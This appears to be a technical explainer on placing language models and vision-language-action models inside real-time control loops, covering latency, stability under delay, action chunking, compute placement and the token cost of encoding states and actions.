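# Language models in real-time control loops: delay, cost, memory, unpredictability and physical grounding

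## Control loops and the places a language model can take in them

A control loop is the repeated cycle of measuring a physical system, choosing an action and applying it. Thermostats, cruise control, insulin pumps and robot arms all work this way. For most of the history of automation, the part that chooses the action has been a formula or a short program that engineers could analyse on paper. Since 2022 researchers have been trying large language models in its place. These models, which are behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text, and now images, to continue the text they are given. They are attractive because they can take an instruction in plain words and bring general knowledge to it. They are difficult to use in a control loop because the physical system keeps changing while they compute.

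### The loop in a heated room

A room with a gas boiler, a radiator and a thermostat set to 20°C is a simple example of a control loop. The room is the plant, the engineering term for the physical system being controlled. A thermometer is the sensor. The thermostat is the controller, which subtracts the measured temperature from 20°C and turns the difference, called the error, into a command. The boiler is the actuator, which carries out the command. Heat changes the room's temperature, the thermometer measures the change, and the next command depends on that measurement. Using the result of one action to choose the next is called feedback. It lets a very simple controller compensate for an open window it has no information about.

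The crudest rule switches the boiler on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5. Industry mostly uses something finer, the PID controller (for proportional, integral, derivative), which sets the heating power *u* from the error *e*:

u = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt

The first term responds to how cold the room is now, the second to how long it has been cold, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The constants P, I and D are the gains, and much of a control engineer's work is choosing them so that the room warms quickly without overshooting.

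Timing matters as much as the rule. The interval between readings is the sampling period, say one minute. Suppose the boiler warms the room by a tenth of a degree per minute. If the command to switch off comes ten minutes late, the room ends up a degree too warm; if it comes a second late, nobody will notice. The deadline is the latest moment at which an action is still useful or safe, and for the comfort of a room it is minutes away. Engineers call this soft real time, meaning that a late command is less valuable than one on time but still has some value. In hard real time, a late command counts as a failure, however good the command was. The same boiler also has a hard deadline. If the flame goes out while the gas valve is open, the valve has to close within seconds, every time.

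Robot arms need much faster control than thermostats. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), a study of the computing load of robot models, puts the control period for tasks that involve contact with objects at 33 milliseconds or less, roughly 1,800 times shorter than the thermostat's minute. A real robot cannot pause time as a simulator can, so when the computation takes longer than the control period, the robot repeats stale actions and its motion becomes visibly jerky.

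The deadline for a new command depends on what the machine does in the meantime. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a way of selecting models for a given robot, separates two cases. If the robot repeats its last command whenever a new one fails to arrive, the deadline equals the control period, the interval at which it needs a command. If a lower-level controller can keep following the last plan using fresh measurements, the deadline extends to the moment when that controller needs a new plan. The latency to compare with this deadline is the time from taking a measurement to having the action that responds to it. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* includes the time for preparing the data, running the model (inference), processing the output and sending it, and uses the 95th percentile because an average would hide the slow cases that cause problems.

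### How a language model arrives at an output

A language model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often a few letters long. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, write the probability of a whole text W as a product in which each piece depends on all the pieces before it:

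p(W) = p(w₀) · p(w₁ | w₀) · p(w₂ | w₀, w₁) · …

A language model generates its output one token at a time, so a long answer takes longer than a short one. The software usually picks each token with some element of chance, so the same reading can lead to different commands on different runs. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once, and it has to hold the instructions, sensor readings, camera images and the model's own output so far. To apply its formula, a digital PID controller needs to store only two numbers, the running total of the error and the previous error. A language model's record of the room is a transcript that grows by one reading a minute, or 1,440 a day, until it fills the window and has to be cut or summarised.

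### Four roles, from the drawing board to the boiler switch

The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, by University of Wollongong engineers Du and Chan (2026), orders the roles a language model can take by how tightly they tie it to the fast loop: writing a controller at design time, supervising, planning, and acting as the policy inside the loop.

At design time, the model writes the controller but takes no part in running it. Someone describes the boiler and the radiator, asks for a thermostat program, tests it and installs it. In *When control meets large language models*, a survey from Tallinn University of Technology, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, the equation of a plant and asked for PID gains that would bring it to its target in under a second with less than 20 percent overshoot. The model returned gains of 10.25,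 48.6 and 1.4. In simulation, the response was fast enough but overshot by about 20 percent, right at the limit. An engineer who sees that can ask for new gains before running the controller on the plant. Du and Chan consider the guarantees strongest for design-time use, because classical methods can verify the finished program before it runs.

A model acting as a supervisor runs alongside the loop and adjusts only the goals, limits or settings of a faster controller. It might read the calendar and the weather forecast every half hour and raise a thermostat's target from 17 to 21 degrees before a meeting. The thermostat controls the heating to reach that target, and keeps using the last target if the model fails to respond. Nosrati and colleagues describe a variant in which the model monitors the plant's response and keeps revising the PID gains.

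A planner breaks an instruction into steps and hands each step to a ready-made routine. Given "get the hall ready for tonight's concert", it might list closing the vents, heating to 19 degrees, and turning the boiler off when the audience arrives. Planning and supervising overlap, and Du and Chan classify SayCan, the best-known early planner, under both.

An in-loop policy chooses the actions at every step or every few steps. In the thermostat example, the model replaces the thermostat, receiving "18.7" and writing "on". Du and Chan argue that formal guarantees weaken with each move toward the plant and have almost disappeared at this point, so any protection has to come from outside the model, such as a safety filter that blocks commands leading out of a defined safe region.

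A model's role in the control loop can matter as much as the choice of model. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published in July, tested the same models in several roles on the same robot bodies. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote Python programs that balanced a simulated four-legged robot about as well as those written by the best Claude models, but they performed far worse than those models when commanding the motors directly. On kitchen tasks with a simulated arm, the best model completed 5.5 percent of attempts when it issued each movement itself, and every model did substantially better when a pretrained robot policy proposed the movements. The direct-control figures may overstate real-time performance because the team paused the simulator while the models computed.

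### General models and vision-language-action models

This literature uses "language model" for two different kinds of model. A general model, such as Claude or GPT, is one that a company sells for many purposes, and it can usually read images. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a language model that can read images and has been trained further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs movements. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term VLA. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot control with OpenAI's GPT-6, distinguishes the two kinds by their training data: VLAs learn from large robot datasets, while more recent work controls the robot with a general-purpose model that has had no robot training.

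A good many claims hold for one and fail for the other. Nosrati and colleagues explain the trouble that language models have with physical dynamics by the fact that they train solely on text. That cannot be the explanation for a VLA, which has seen thousands of recorded movements and the camera images that went with them. Size is another case. *Beyond LLM Serving* ran four robot policies on a single graphics card and on a small computer of the sort that fits inside a robot, whereas the largest general models run in data centres and reach the robot over a network. (The first VLA needed a data centre too, so this is a difference of habit and size more than of principle.)

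General models and VLAs also have different strengths. Berman and colleagues paired general models with a VLA called MolmoAct, letting the general model accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. On the standard tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone because the general models kept interfering with good proposals. But some of the general models completed a share of three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. The complaint that language models cannot move a robot arm reliably therefore fits the general models in that test, but not MolmoAct on familiar tasks. The complaint that they cannot go beyond their robot training applies only to VLAs, because the general models had no such training.

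### From SayCan to GPT-6 Astra

SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues built at Google in 2022, made the planning role familiar. A language model will answer "I spilled my drink, can you help?" by suggesting a vacuum cleaner, whether or not there is one in the room. SayCan therefore limited the model to a fixed set of robot skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The team proposed 551 skills and used the ones that worked best. For each skill, the system multiplied two probabilities. The language model estimated how likely the description was to be a sensible next step for the instruction, and a value function, which the team had trained by trial and error in simulation, estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from where the robot stood. When no sponge was in view, "pick up the sponge" had a low probability of success, so "find a sponge" scored highest. The robot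 carried out the highest-scoring skill, the system added it to the text, and the scoring repeated until "done" scored highest.

Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84 percent of the plans correct and 74 percent of the executions successful. In a real office kitchen, those figures were 81 and 60 percent, so the language model's planning carried over to the new room better than the ready-made skills did. Without the value functions, only 67 percent of the plans in the mock kitchen were correct.

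RT-2 generates a robot's motions directly instead of choosing from a repertoire of skills. According to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026), Google already had a model, PaLM-E, that wrote commands such as "move the blue block to the left", which a second, smaller model translated into motion. The RT-2 team dropped the smaller model and trained the large one to output the motion itself. They trained it on ordinary web data and more than 130,000 demonstrations, which people had recorded by steering 13 robots over 17 months.

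RT-2 treated robot movement as text. Brohan and colleagues divided each dimension of movement into 256 steps, so that an action became a string of eight whole numbers, for example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The first number signals whether the task is over, the next three shift the gripper, three more rotate it, and the last opens or closes it. The robot moves a few inches, the camera takes a new picture, and the model writes another string. This is a full control loop, with a language model as in-loop policy. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran in the cloud and was slow, producing one to three commands a second. RT-2 could move a can of Coke to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who did not appear in its robot data, but it had no physical skills beyond those in the demonstrations.

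For the next three years, most work on direct control followed the VLA recipe. One exception, described in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), came in 2024, when Kwon and colleagues had GPT-4 write complete gripper paths without any robot training, though separate models located the objects. The approach drew wide attention only after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Earlier general models had mostly given high-level instructions to a robotics model, but Astra specified the gripper positions itself. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a report by the Galbot Team, also highlighted its ability to generate numerical robot actions. By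 October, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) listed five technical reports on Astra as a closed-loop policy.

The pilot study in *VICTR* (2026) gives an example of such a loop. Astra received the instruction, live images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and the measured state of the arms. It reasoned about the scene and then submitted changes in gripper position for the next one to three seconds. An executor carried out those changes, the cameras supplied new images, and Astra planned the next set. The loop used no VLA or other learned robot policy.

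### The argument for the laboratory

Roboticists were impressed and doubtful at once. "Currently it's not very useful," Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams. Zeyu Shen of Princeton objected that Astra is too slow, does not react well to sudden changes, and is far too large to run on board a robot. Most of these doubts predate Astra. Nosrati and colleagues had collected them in February 2026, in a list of what stands in the way of putting language models directly into control loops. Arranged as an argument, they come to this:

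1. Language models are too slow. Their latency exceeds the deadlines of physical systems.
2. They cost too much to run at every step of a loop.
3. They hold too little history, because the context window limits how much of the plant's past they can take into account.
4. Nobody can predict their outputs well enough. The same situation can produce different commands, and some of them will be wrong.
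5. They lack physical grounding, meaning a dependable link between their internal descriptions and the distances, forces and timing of the real plant.
6. Therefore systems that depend on them for control stay in the laboratory.

The survey by Nosrati and colleagues lists limited grounding in system dynamics, token limits that constrain long-horizon planning, sensitivity to prompt wording, inconsistent reasoning and numerical errors, delays and network failures in commercial services, and heavy computational demands. The premise about cost has to be inferred from the last item, since the survey is mainly concerned with computation rather than price. The survey reports that experiments have mostly stayed in simulation or on small-scale hardware, with minimal industrial testing. It concludes that transfer to realistic industrial settings is unproven, not that it is impossible. It also calls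 robotics the clearest evidence that language models can work as components inside the loop.

Whether a model is too slow, is too expensive or has too little memory depends on the plant it controls, so those premises can be true of a robot arm that allows 33 milliseconds for a response and false of a room that allows minutes. Unpredictability and poor grounding look more like properties of the model, but how much harm they do depends on what a wrong command can break. The argument also assumes that the model is the in-loop policy, or at least that nothing else in the system makes up for its faults. If the model instead writes a thermostat program in advance, its slowness, expense and limited memory need not affect how well the room is heated.

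## How long a model takes and how long a machine can wait

Robot models from 2025 and 2026 take from less than a tenth of a second to more than six seconds to produce one answer. Depending on the plant, a controller may have twenty milliseconds or half an hour to respond.

### What a delay consists of

For a model that writes its answer token by token, the delay is roughly

L = sensing + network + prompt + (reasoning tokens + output tokens) × time per token + execution

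Sensing means capturing a camera image and converting it into the format the model needs. If the model runs on a distant computer, the image has to cross a network and the answer has to cross back. The model reads the prompt's tokens in parallel, which takes much less time per token than writing tokens one by one. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and each reasoning token takes as long to write as any other. Execution, the time the motors need to carry out the command, comes after the latency, but the plant still has to wait for it.

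*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives figures for π0, a VLA with 3 billion parameters whose robot needs a command every 20 milliseconds. On a fast desktop graphics card, processing the prompt takes 46 milliseconds, so two commands are due before the model begins its answer. A wired network connection adds 13 milliseconds in perfect conditions.

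Writing can take far longer than that. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 openly available VLAs on a Jetson AGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer for robots. They gave every model the same two camera images and split each call into seven stages, from preparing the images to handing over the finished commands. The fastest model, X-VLA, took 77 milliseconds and the slowest, VLA-0, took 6.3 seconds. VLA-0 writes its movements as decimal numbers, which come to 208 tokens at about 30 milliseconds each and account for 99 percent of the call time. In two models that reason in text before they move, the reasoning accounts for about 91 percent of the call time.

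Across all the models, parameter count accounted for only 9 percent of the variation in latency on the Jetson (on a logarithmic scale). VLA-0, with 3.8 billion parameters, is 53 times slower than NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, which has 3.1 billion. GR00T uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers for a whole series of movements and refines them all together in a few passes. A VLA's delay therefore depends largely on how it produces its answer, which designers can change without making the model smaller.

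### Why the average misleads

The average delay doesn't show whether a model is fast enough for a control loop. Suppose a machine can wait 0.3 seconds, and 99 calls out of 100 take 0.2 seconds while the hundredth takes 5. The average is about 0.25 seconds, but a loop that calls the model about once a second would miss its deadline some 35 times an hour. That may be tolerable if each miss means a dropped cup, but not if it means a fall.

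Language models are prone to such slow calls because the length of their answers depends on the situation. Xu and colleagues ran each VLA on 24 frames from a single episode. Latency varied by 12 to 122 percent in the four configurations whose token count depended on the scene.

Response times can vary much more with general models. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on games and web tasks that continue while the model computes. One task was gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row, with ten seconds allowed per move. Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting averaged 3.4 seconds per decision across the benchmark. But on its first move in one gomoku game, it wrote 1,501 tokens, repeatedly checking coordinates, and answered after 12.5 seconds, when the time for the move had already expired.

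A shared server can also slow calls. *Beyond Link Quality* (2026) describes a robot that sends questions about camera images to a server over a private 5G network, with a round trip of only about 16 milliseconds. But when other clients fill the server's queue, a robot that cannot observe the server's load keeps sending requests and misses its latency limits, even over a good radio link.

A variable delay is also harder to compensate for. If every answer took exactly half a second, engineers could have the model plan for the situation half a second ahead. When the delay is usually short but occasionally very long, they have to estimate it. Black and colleagues' software forecasts the next delay from recent ones, which works as long as the next call resembles the last few.

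### How much delay a plant tolerates

The plants that tolerate least delay are those that run away from their target if left alone, such as a pole balanced on end. Let *x* be the distance from balance and *a* the rate at which it grows without control, so that dx/dt = a·x. A simple proportional controller pushes back with strength *k*, using a measurement that is τ seconds old:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

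Solutions have the form e^(st), and substituting this gives

s = a − k·e^(−sτ)

The loop is stable if every *s* that satisfies this equation has a negative real part, because then every deviation dies away.

The gain *k* has to be greater than *a*, or the push is too weak to overcome the fall. The delay also sets an upper limit on the gain, since a strong push that arrives late overshoots and starts an oscillation. At the upper limit the oscillation neither grows nor shrinks, so *s* is purely imaginary, s = iω. Separating the real and imaginary parts gives

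a = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ)

Dividing the second by the first and rearranging gives

tan(ωτ) / (ωτ) = 1 / (aτ)

The left side is greater than 1 for every angle ωτ between zero and 90 degrees, and it approaches 1 as the angle approaches zero. The equation therefore has a solution in that range only if aτ is less than 1. When aτ is 0.5, the gain can lie anywhere between *a* and about 2.5 times *a*. The upper limit falls to 1.17 times *a* when aτ is 0.9, and it meets the lower limit when aτ is 1, leaving no gain that works.

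For a one-metre pole on a hinge, with its weight at the top, *a* is the square root of gravity divided by length, √(9.81/1), or about 3.1 per second. If the controller feeds back only the falling mode, the combination of tilt and speed that grows, the delay must stay below 1/*a*, or about 0.3 seconds. A controller that weights tilt and speed separately can raise the limit to √2/*a*, about 0.45 seconds. Shorter poles fall faster, and for a ten-centimetre pole the first limit is about 0.1 seconds. A practical controller needs to stay well below these limits, because near them even a tiny error in the gain makes the pole fall.

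Prediction can relax the bound. A controller that has the plant's equation and a record of its own recent commands can calculate where the pole will be when the new command arrives, and respond to that position instead of the old measurement. With a perfect model of the plant, the stability condition then no longer depends on the delay. But nobody can predict a gust of wind or a nudge from a passer-by. Such a disturbance grows by a factor of e^(aτ) before the controller's first response to it arrives. For the one-metre pole, that factor is about 2.6 after 0.3 seconds and 23 after one second. After 3.3 seconds it is more than 30,000, which in practice means that the pole has fallen. Errors in the measurement or in the prediction grow in the same way.

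In a heated room, by contrast, a deviation in temperature shrinks by itself over many minutes if the heating stays constant, so a missed command lets the room drift without causing a runaway. If the controller's gain is below the rate at which the deviation shrinks, *b*, no delay can make the loop unstable. With the boiler described earlier, even a half-hour delay would put the temperature off by only about three degrees, which is unpleasant but seldom dangerous. Greenhouse air also changes slowly, which is one reason researchers have tried language models there.

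### General models against the clock

GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning set low averaged 3.3 seconds per decision in Realtime-Bench, about ten times the delay that the one-metre pole allows. Walking robots usually need commands even faster. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes an attempt to have Astra set the joint positions of a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, 50 times a second. Astra could not keep up, so the simulation paused at every call, and 250 calls produced about five seconds of walking. At 3.3 seconds each, those calls would take nearly 14 minutes. Astra could work out how to move the legs for those five seconds, but a real robot would have fallen long before the second command arrived.

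A model controlling a tabletop robot arm has much more time. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* measured an average of 7.82 minutes per episode for Astra on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated household tasks with changes in lighting, camera position and layout. That was 8.6 to 9.1 times as long as starVLA, a family of VLAs trained for such tasks, so starVLA took under a minute. On RoboDojo, a harder set that includes memory and precision tasks, Astra averaged 28.43 minutes, more than ten times as long as starVLA. Ratios on two other benchmarks were between 9.1 and 10.6. The evaluation settings were not directly comparable, so it is safer to say that Astra was roughly ten times slower than to rely on the exact ratios.

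The slowness did not make Astra fail more often on LIBERO-Plus. It completed 83.5 percent of attempts, against about 85 percent for the two starVLA models the team retested. The simulated world moves only while the robot carries out a command, so a slow answer only makes the run longer. Delay is nearly as harmless with a real block on a table. On a physical two-armed robot, some runs lasted about 20 minutes because of repeated attempts and corrections, but simple pick-and-place succeeded in all five trials without a demonstration. In tasks like these, a tenfold difference in speed would matter greatly to a factory's productivity, but it would not make the control loop fail.

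### Three clocks

Many tests of general models pause the simulator while the model computes, as Berman and colleagues did in *Claude plays robotics*. Realtime-Bench shows how much difference the pause can make. Tang and colleagues built 50 tasks in which the situation changes whether or not the model acts. Thirty are web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes, and twenty are games, such as steering a snake towards apples. They ran six of their twelve models under three clocks:

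- The wall clock lets the task run in real time. If the model takes four seconds to answer, the task is four seconds further on when the action arrives.
- The paused clock stops the task while the model computes, so thinking costs no time at all.
- The token clock charges a fixed amount of task time for every token the model writes, whatever the speed of the computer.

The token clock's delay is

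Δt = n / (B·f)

where *n* is the number of tokens, *f* the number of observations per second and *B* the number of tokens that fit between two observations. With one observation per second and B at 64, the 1,501 tokens of the gomoku move would cost 23 seconds. An earlier benchmark, *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, had also tested agents in changing surroundings, and found that models struggled both when they had to reply quickly and when they could plan at length. The token clock is useful because a poor result under the wall clock could come from a busy server or from a model that writes too much. Charging every model the same price per token leaves only the second explanation.

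With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70 percent of tasks under the paused clock. They completed 14 and 24 percent under the wall clock, and 30 and 34 percent under the token clock. Faster computers would therefore recover only part of this loss, at least at the token rate that Tang and colleagues chose. Most models improved when they counted less time per token.

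More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was paused while they reasoned, but it could hurt performance when the clock kept running. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42 to 58 percent under the paused clock but fell from 16 to 8 percent under the wall clock. Kimi K3 still improved under the token clock, from 24 to 36 percent.

All twelve models ran under the wall clock. The table gives a selection of their results, averaged over three runs.

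| Model and reasoning setting | Mean time per decision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 4.0 s | 42.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 3.3 s | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 2.7 s | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | 6.5 s | 16.7% |
| GPT Realtime 2, low | 1.6 s | 15.3% |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.5 s | 12.0% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 1.1 s | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3, high | 7.2 s | 6.7% |

Jev 1.13, which picks from a list of possible actions instead of writing text, was the fastest model but still did poorly. It could attempt only the web tasks, and the reported percentages appear to count the games as failures. On the web tasks alone, its success rate is about 20 percent, still far below Astra's 52 percent. The three models without adjustable reasoning, including Jev, rarely failed because they reasoned for too long. They were more likely than the others to choose wrongly between acting and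 waiting.

Tang and colleagues also had 27 people try the tasks. In the games, people succeeded 72 percent of the time and the best model 31.7 percent. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, which had long and unfamiliar rules, people succeeded only 7.3 percent of the time. These percentages do not carry over to robotics, because none of the tasks involves a physical machine and one observation per second would be very little for a robot. However, the games continue while a model is choosing its action, which is the feature that matters most for control.

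### Sending several actions at once

The most common remedy for a slow model is to have it produce many actions per call. The model outputs a series of, say, 50 movements, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the next call. If a call takes *T* seconds and produces *H* actions, the model takes *T*/*H* seconds per action, and it keeps up as long as this is shorter than the control period. Xu and colleagues applied this test to a simulated robot that takes 20 commands a second, and only 10 of their 19 configurations passed on the Jetson without further optimisation. A model with slow calls can still have a low time per action if its chunks are long. π0.5, the successor to π0, took 4.4 times as long per call as a model named VLA-Adapter but less time per action, because it produced 50 actions at a time and VLA-Adapter only 8.

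The price is that the robot moves without looking. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, worked out the longest time that can pass between a change in the scene and the robot's first response to it. In the worst case, the change happens just after the camera has taken its picture. The robot finishes the current computation, which takes *L*, then carries out the whole chunk, which takes *D*, and then needs another computation before it can respond:

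worst-case reaction time = D + 2L

For π0.5 on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, *L* is 23 milliseconds. With half-second chunks, the worst-case delay is 546 milliseconds, nearly all of it due to the chunk. In that time, a disturbance to the one-metre pole would grow more than fivefold. A model can therefore supply 50 commands a second and still respond too slowly for the pole. Shorter chunks reduce the delay but create more joins between chunks, and at each join the new plan may conflict with the old one. If the robot also stops to compute at every join, its motion becomes jerky, unlike the motion in the model's training data.

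### Computing the next actions while the last ones run

The robot can avoid these stops if the model computes the next chunk while the current one is still running. But if nothing keeps the two chunks consistent, they can conflict. Black and colleagues give the example of an arm approaching an obstacle. The old chunk takes the arm over the obstacle, while the new one, which the model chose from a slightly later picture, takes it underneath. By the time the new chunk is ready, the arm is already on its way up. Switching chunks at that moment jerks the arm violently, and averaging them could send it into the obstacle.

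Their solution, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one:

1. The software estimates how many control steps the next computation will take. Call this number *d*.
2. The robot will carry out the next *d* actions of the old chunk in any case, so the software fixes them as the beginning of the new chunk.
3. The model fills in the rest so that it fits this beginning, much as image software fills a hole in a photograph. The old plan still influences the steps just after the fixed part, but its weight falls towards zero further ahead.
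4. When the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it at the point it has reached.

With this method, a two-armed robot could light a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds, and it completed the same motion 20 percent faster than when it stopped to compute. The method needs no retraining, but it works only with models that refine a whole chunk at once, such as flow-matching models. It doesn't work with VLA-0 or with a general model that writes its commands as text. The robot must also carry out *d* actions already chosen before it can use the new picture, and the computation cannot take longer than the robot takes to carry out half a chunk. Fitting the new chunk to the old one adds computing time. On the H100, Tang, Sun and colleagues measured 48 milliseconds per computation with real-time chunking, against 23 without it.

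VLASH predicts where the arm will be when the model's answer arrives. Suppose the arm is in position s₁ when a computation begins, and will carry out two more movements, a₁ and a₂, before the answer arrives. Its position will then be s₃ = s₁ + a₁ + a₂. VLASH gives the model the current picture together with this future position, so the new chunk starts from where the arm will be. Changing the input is not enough, because VLAs tend to rely on the picture and make little use of the position. VLASH therefore also fine-tunes the model on examples that combine one picture with several later positions and the movements that belong to each.

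Since the robot no longer has to finish a chunk before it looks again, the worst-case reaction time falls from *D* + 2*L* to 2*L*, or from 546 to 46 milliseconds on the H100. This gain comes from computing continuously, and any method that does so removes *D*. The prediction makes the fast reaction usable, as a ping-pong experiment with π0.5 on a laptop showed. The robot returned 11 of 20 serves with VLASH and none when it stopped to compute, switched chunks naively or used real-time chunking. In a game of whack-a-mole, it averaged 28.8 hits per round with VLASH, 11.0 with real-time chunking and 3.2 when it stopped to compute.

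These results suggest that models built on language models can be fast enough for some real-time control, but the results have limits. VLASH predicts the position of the arm but not that of the ball, so the model's view of the ball still dates from when the computation began. On standard simulated tasks, a delay of one or two control steps did no harm, but a delay of three steps lowered π0.5's success rate from 96.8 to 94.6 percent. For the ping-pong games, the team also merged neighbouring movements into larger ones so that the arm could move fast enough, which makes its motion coarser. The result of 11 out of 20, though promising for a research robot, would be poor for a machine that must not miss.

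### Smaller models and nearer computers

The other way to save time is to shorten the computation. A small model can run on the robot and avoid the network, though it may be less capable. In the VLASH experiments, SmolVLA, with 0.45 billion parameters, completed 79.0 percent of simulated tasks under ideal timing, while π0.5, with about 4 billion, completed 96.8 percent. The models differ in more than size, so size may not explain the whole gap.

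Better software can sometimes make a model fast enough without making it smaller. Xu and colleagues combined several optimisations on the Jetson, including storing the model's parameters with 4 bits each. A call to π0.5 fell from 318 to 44 milliseconds, and one to GR00T N1.7 from 119 to 46. The optimised models produce slightly different movements, and one of the optimisations could reverse a gripper command, opening the hand where the original model would have closed it. The fastest version existed for only those two models. In that version, preparing the images on the Jetson's ordinary processor, which the optimisations left untouched, became a new bottleneck, growing from 12 to 39 percent of the time GR00T's call took.

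On-board computing also uses the robot's battery. In *Offload or Overload* (2026), a Microsoft study of robots that both drive around and handle objects, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues found that smaller on-board graphics processors could not run the full set of programs. Larger ones could, but drained the battery several hours faster. Moving the computation to a server eases both problems but adds network delay, which lowered task accuracy. Sending all the camera data to a distant cloud also required impractical amounts of bandwidth. However, *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics*, a Microsoft Research post from September 2026, reports that computing outside the robot can improve both task success and efficiency.

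The two findings are compatible because offloading shortens the delay only when the server saves more time than the network adds. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) compared a Jetson inside the robot with servers reached over Wi-Fi. The servers answered up to about three times faster, even with the network delay included. But the advantage depends on how well the on-board software performs. For π0.5, the H100's 23 milliseconds plus a 16-millisecond round trip over private 5G total 39 milliseconds, only slightly less than the optimised Jetson's 44. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different set-ups, but it suggests that offloading may improve a robot's battery life more than its speed if the on-board software is good. The robot would also take on the risk of a congested server.

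Moving the server closer would save GPT-6 Astra only a few dozen milliseconds of a 3.3-second delay. Setting the reasoning low saves some time and money, but planning longer chunks of movement helps more. In the *VICTR* pilot, Astra planned one to three seconds of movement at a time. If each plan took 3.3 seconds to compute, the robot would have to pause after even the longest plan, and computing the next plan during the movement would shorten the pause but not remove it. A robot arm over a table can hold still during the pause, but a machine that has to balance would need a faster controller beneath the model to keep it upright.

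## The token cost of describing states and actions

Each token a general model processes adds cost as well as delay. Providers charge for each token the model reads and, at a higher rate, for each token it writes. The cost of a control loop therefore depends on how many tokens it takes to describe the plant's state and the chosen action, and on how often the loop calls the model.

### From readings and movements to tokens

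A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed list. A typical one splits "21.47 °C" into five tokens, "21", ".", "47", "°" and "C". Rounding the reading to 21.5 would not reduce the count, because "5" and "47" are each one token. Adding a time and a label to show what the number refers to, as in "14:03:20 hall air 21.47 °C", brings the reading to about thirteen tokens, so 160 tokens hold about a dozen readings.

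The software divides a camera image into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers that takes the place of a token. With patches 32 pixels wide, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes 64 tokens, and one of 640 by 480 takes 300. Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, kept every picture of an episode in GPT-6 Astra's context. The last request in a typical episode held 148 small pictures and came to about 16,500 tokens, or roughly 110 tokens per picture with all the text included. Smaller pictures take fewer tokens but show less detail. If 256 pixels span a table one metre wide, each pixel covers about 4 millimetres.

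RT-2 divides each dimension of movement into 256 steps, which limits its precision. If a dimension covers a range *R*, the steps are about *R*/256 apart and the rounding error is at most half of that. For a gripper that can shift up to 10 centimetres either way, the steps are about 0.8 millimetres apart and the error is at most about 0.4 millimetres. An error of that size hardly matters when picking up a can of Coke, but it matters when inserting a peg that fits its hole to within a tenth of a millimetre. The model can correct earlier errors when it receives a new picture, but it still cannot command a shift smaller than one step.

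This code becomes very long at high command rates. A two-armed robot with 14 dimensions of movement and 50 commands a second needs 700 tokens for one second of motion. Generating them would take 21 seconds at the 30 milliseconds per token that Xu and colleagues measured for VLA-0. Consecutive commands are also nearly identical, so a model can score well in training by copying the previous command while learning little about the task.

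FAST, an action code that the robotics company Physical Intelligence released in 2025, compresses the movement first, in much the same way as JPEG compresses a photograph:

1. It treats each dimension of a short stretch of movement as a curve over time.
2. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the curve as a sum of waves, from slow to fast, each with a weight.
3. FAST scales and rounds the weights. Arm movements are mostly smooth, so most of the weights for fast waves become zero.
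4. A compression step replaces common runs of the remaining numbers with single tokens.

FAST can reduce the 700 tokens to a few dozen. Its rounding mainly removes small, fast components of the movement. Much of that is tremor, but short taps and abrupt stops on contact are also made up of fast components, so coarse rounding blurs them. A wrong weight in FAST also distorts a whole curve, while a wrong number in RT-2's code corrupts only one dimension of one command.

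On NVIDIA's leaderboard for RoboLab, a set of simulated robot tasks, a VLA using FAST succeeded in 98 of 420 attempts on one group of tasks. A model with binned actions like RT-2's succeeded in 24. The gap suggests that FAST helps, but the two models may differ in more than how they encode actions. π0, which uses flow matching and no action tokens, succeeded in only 27.

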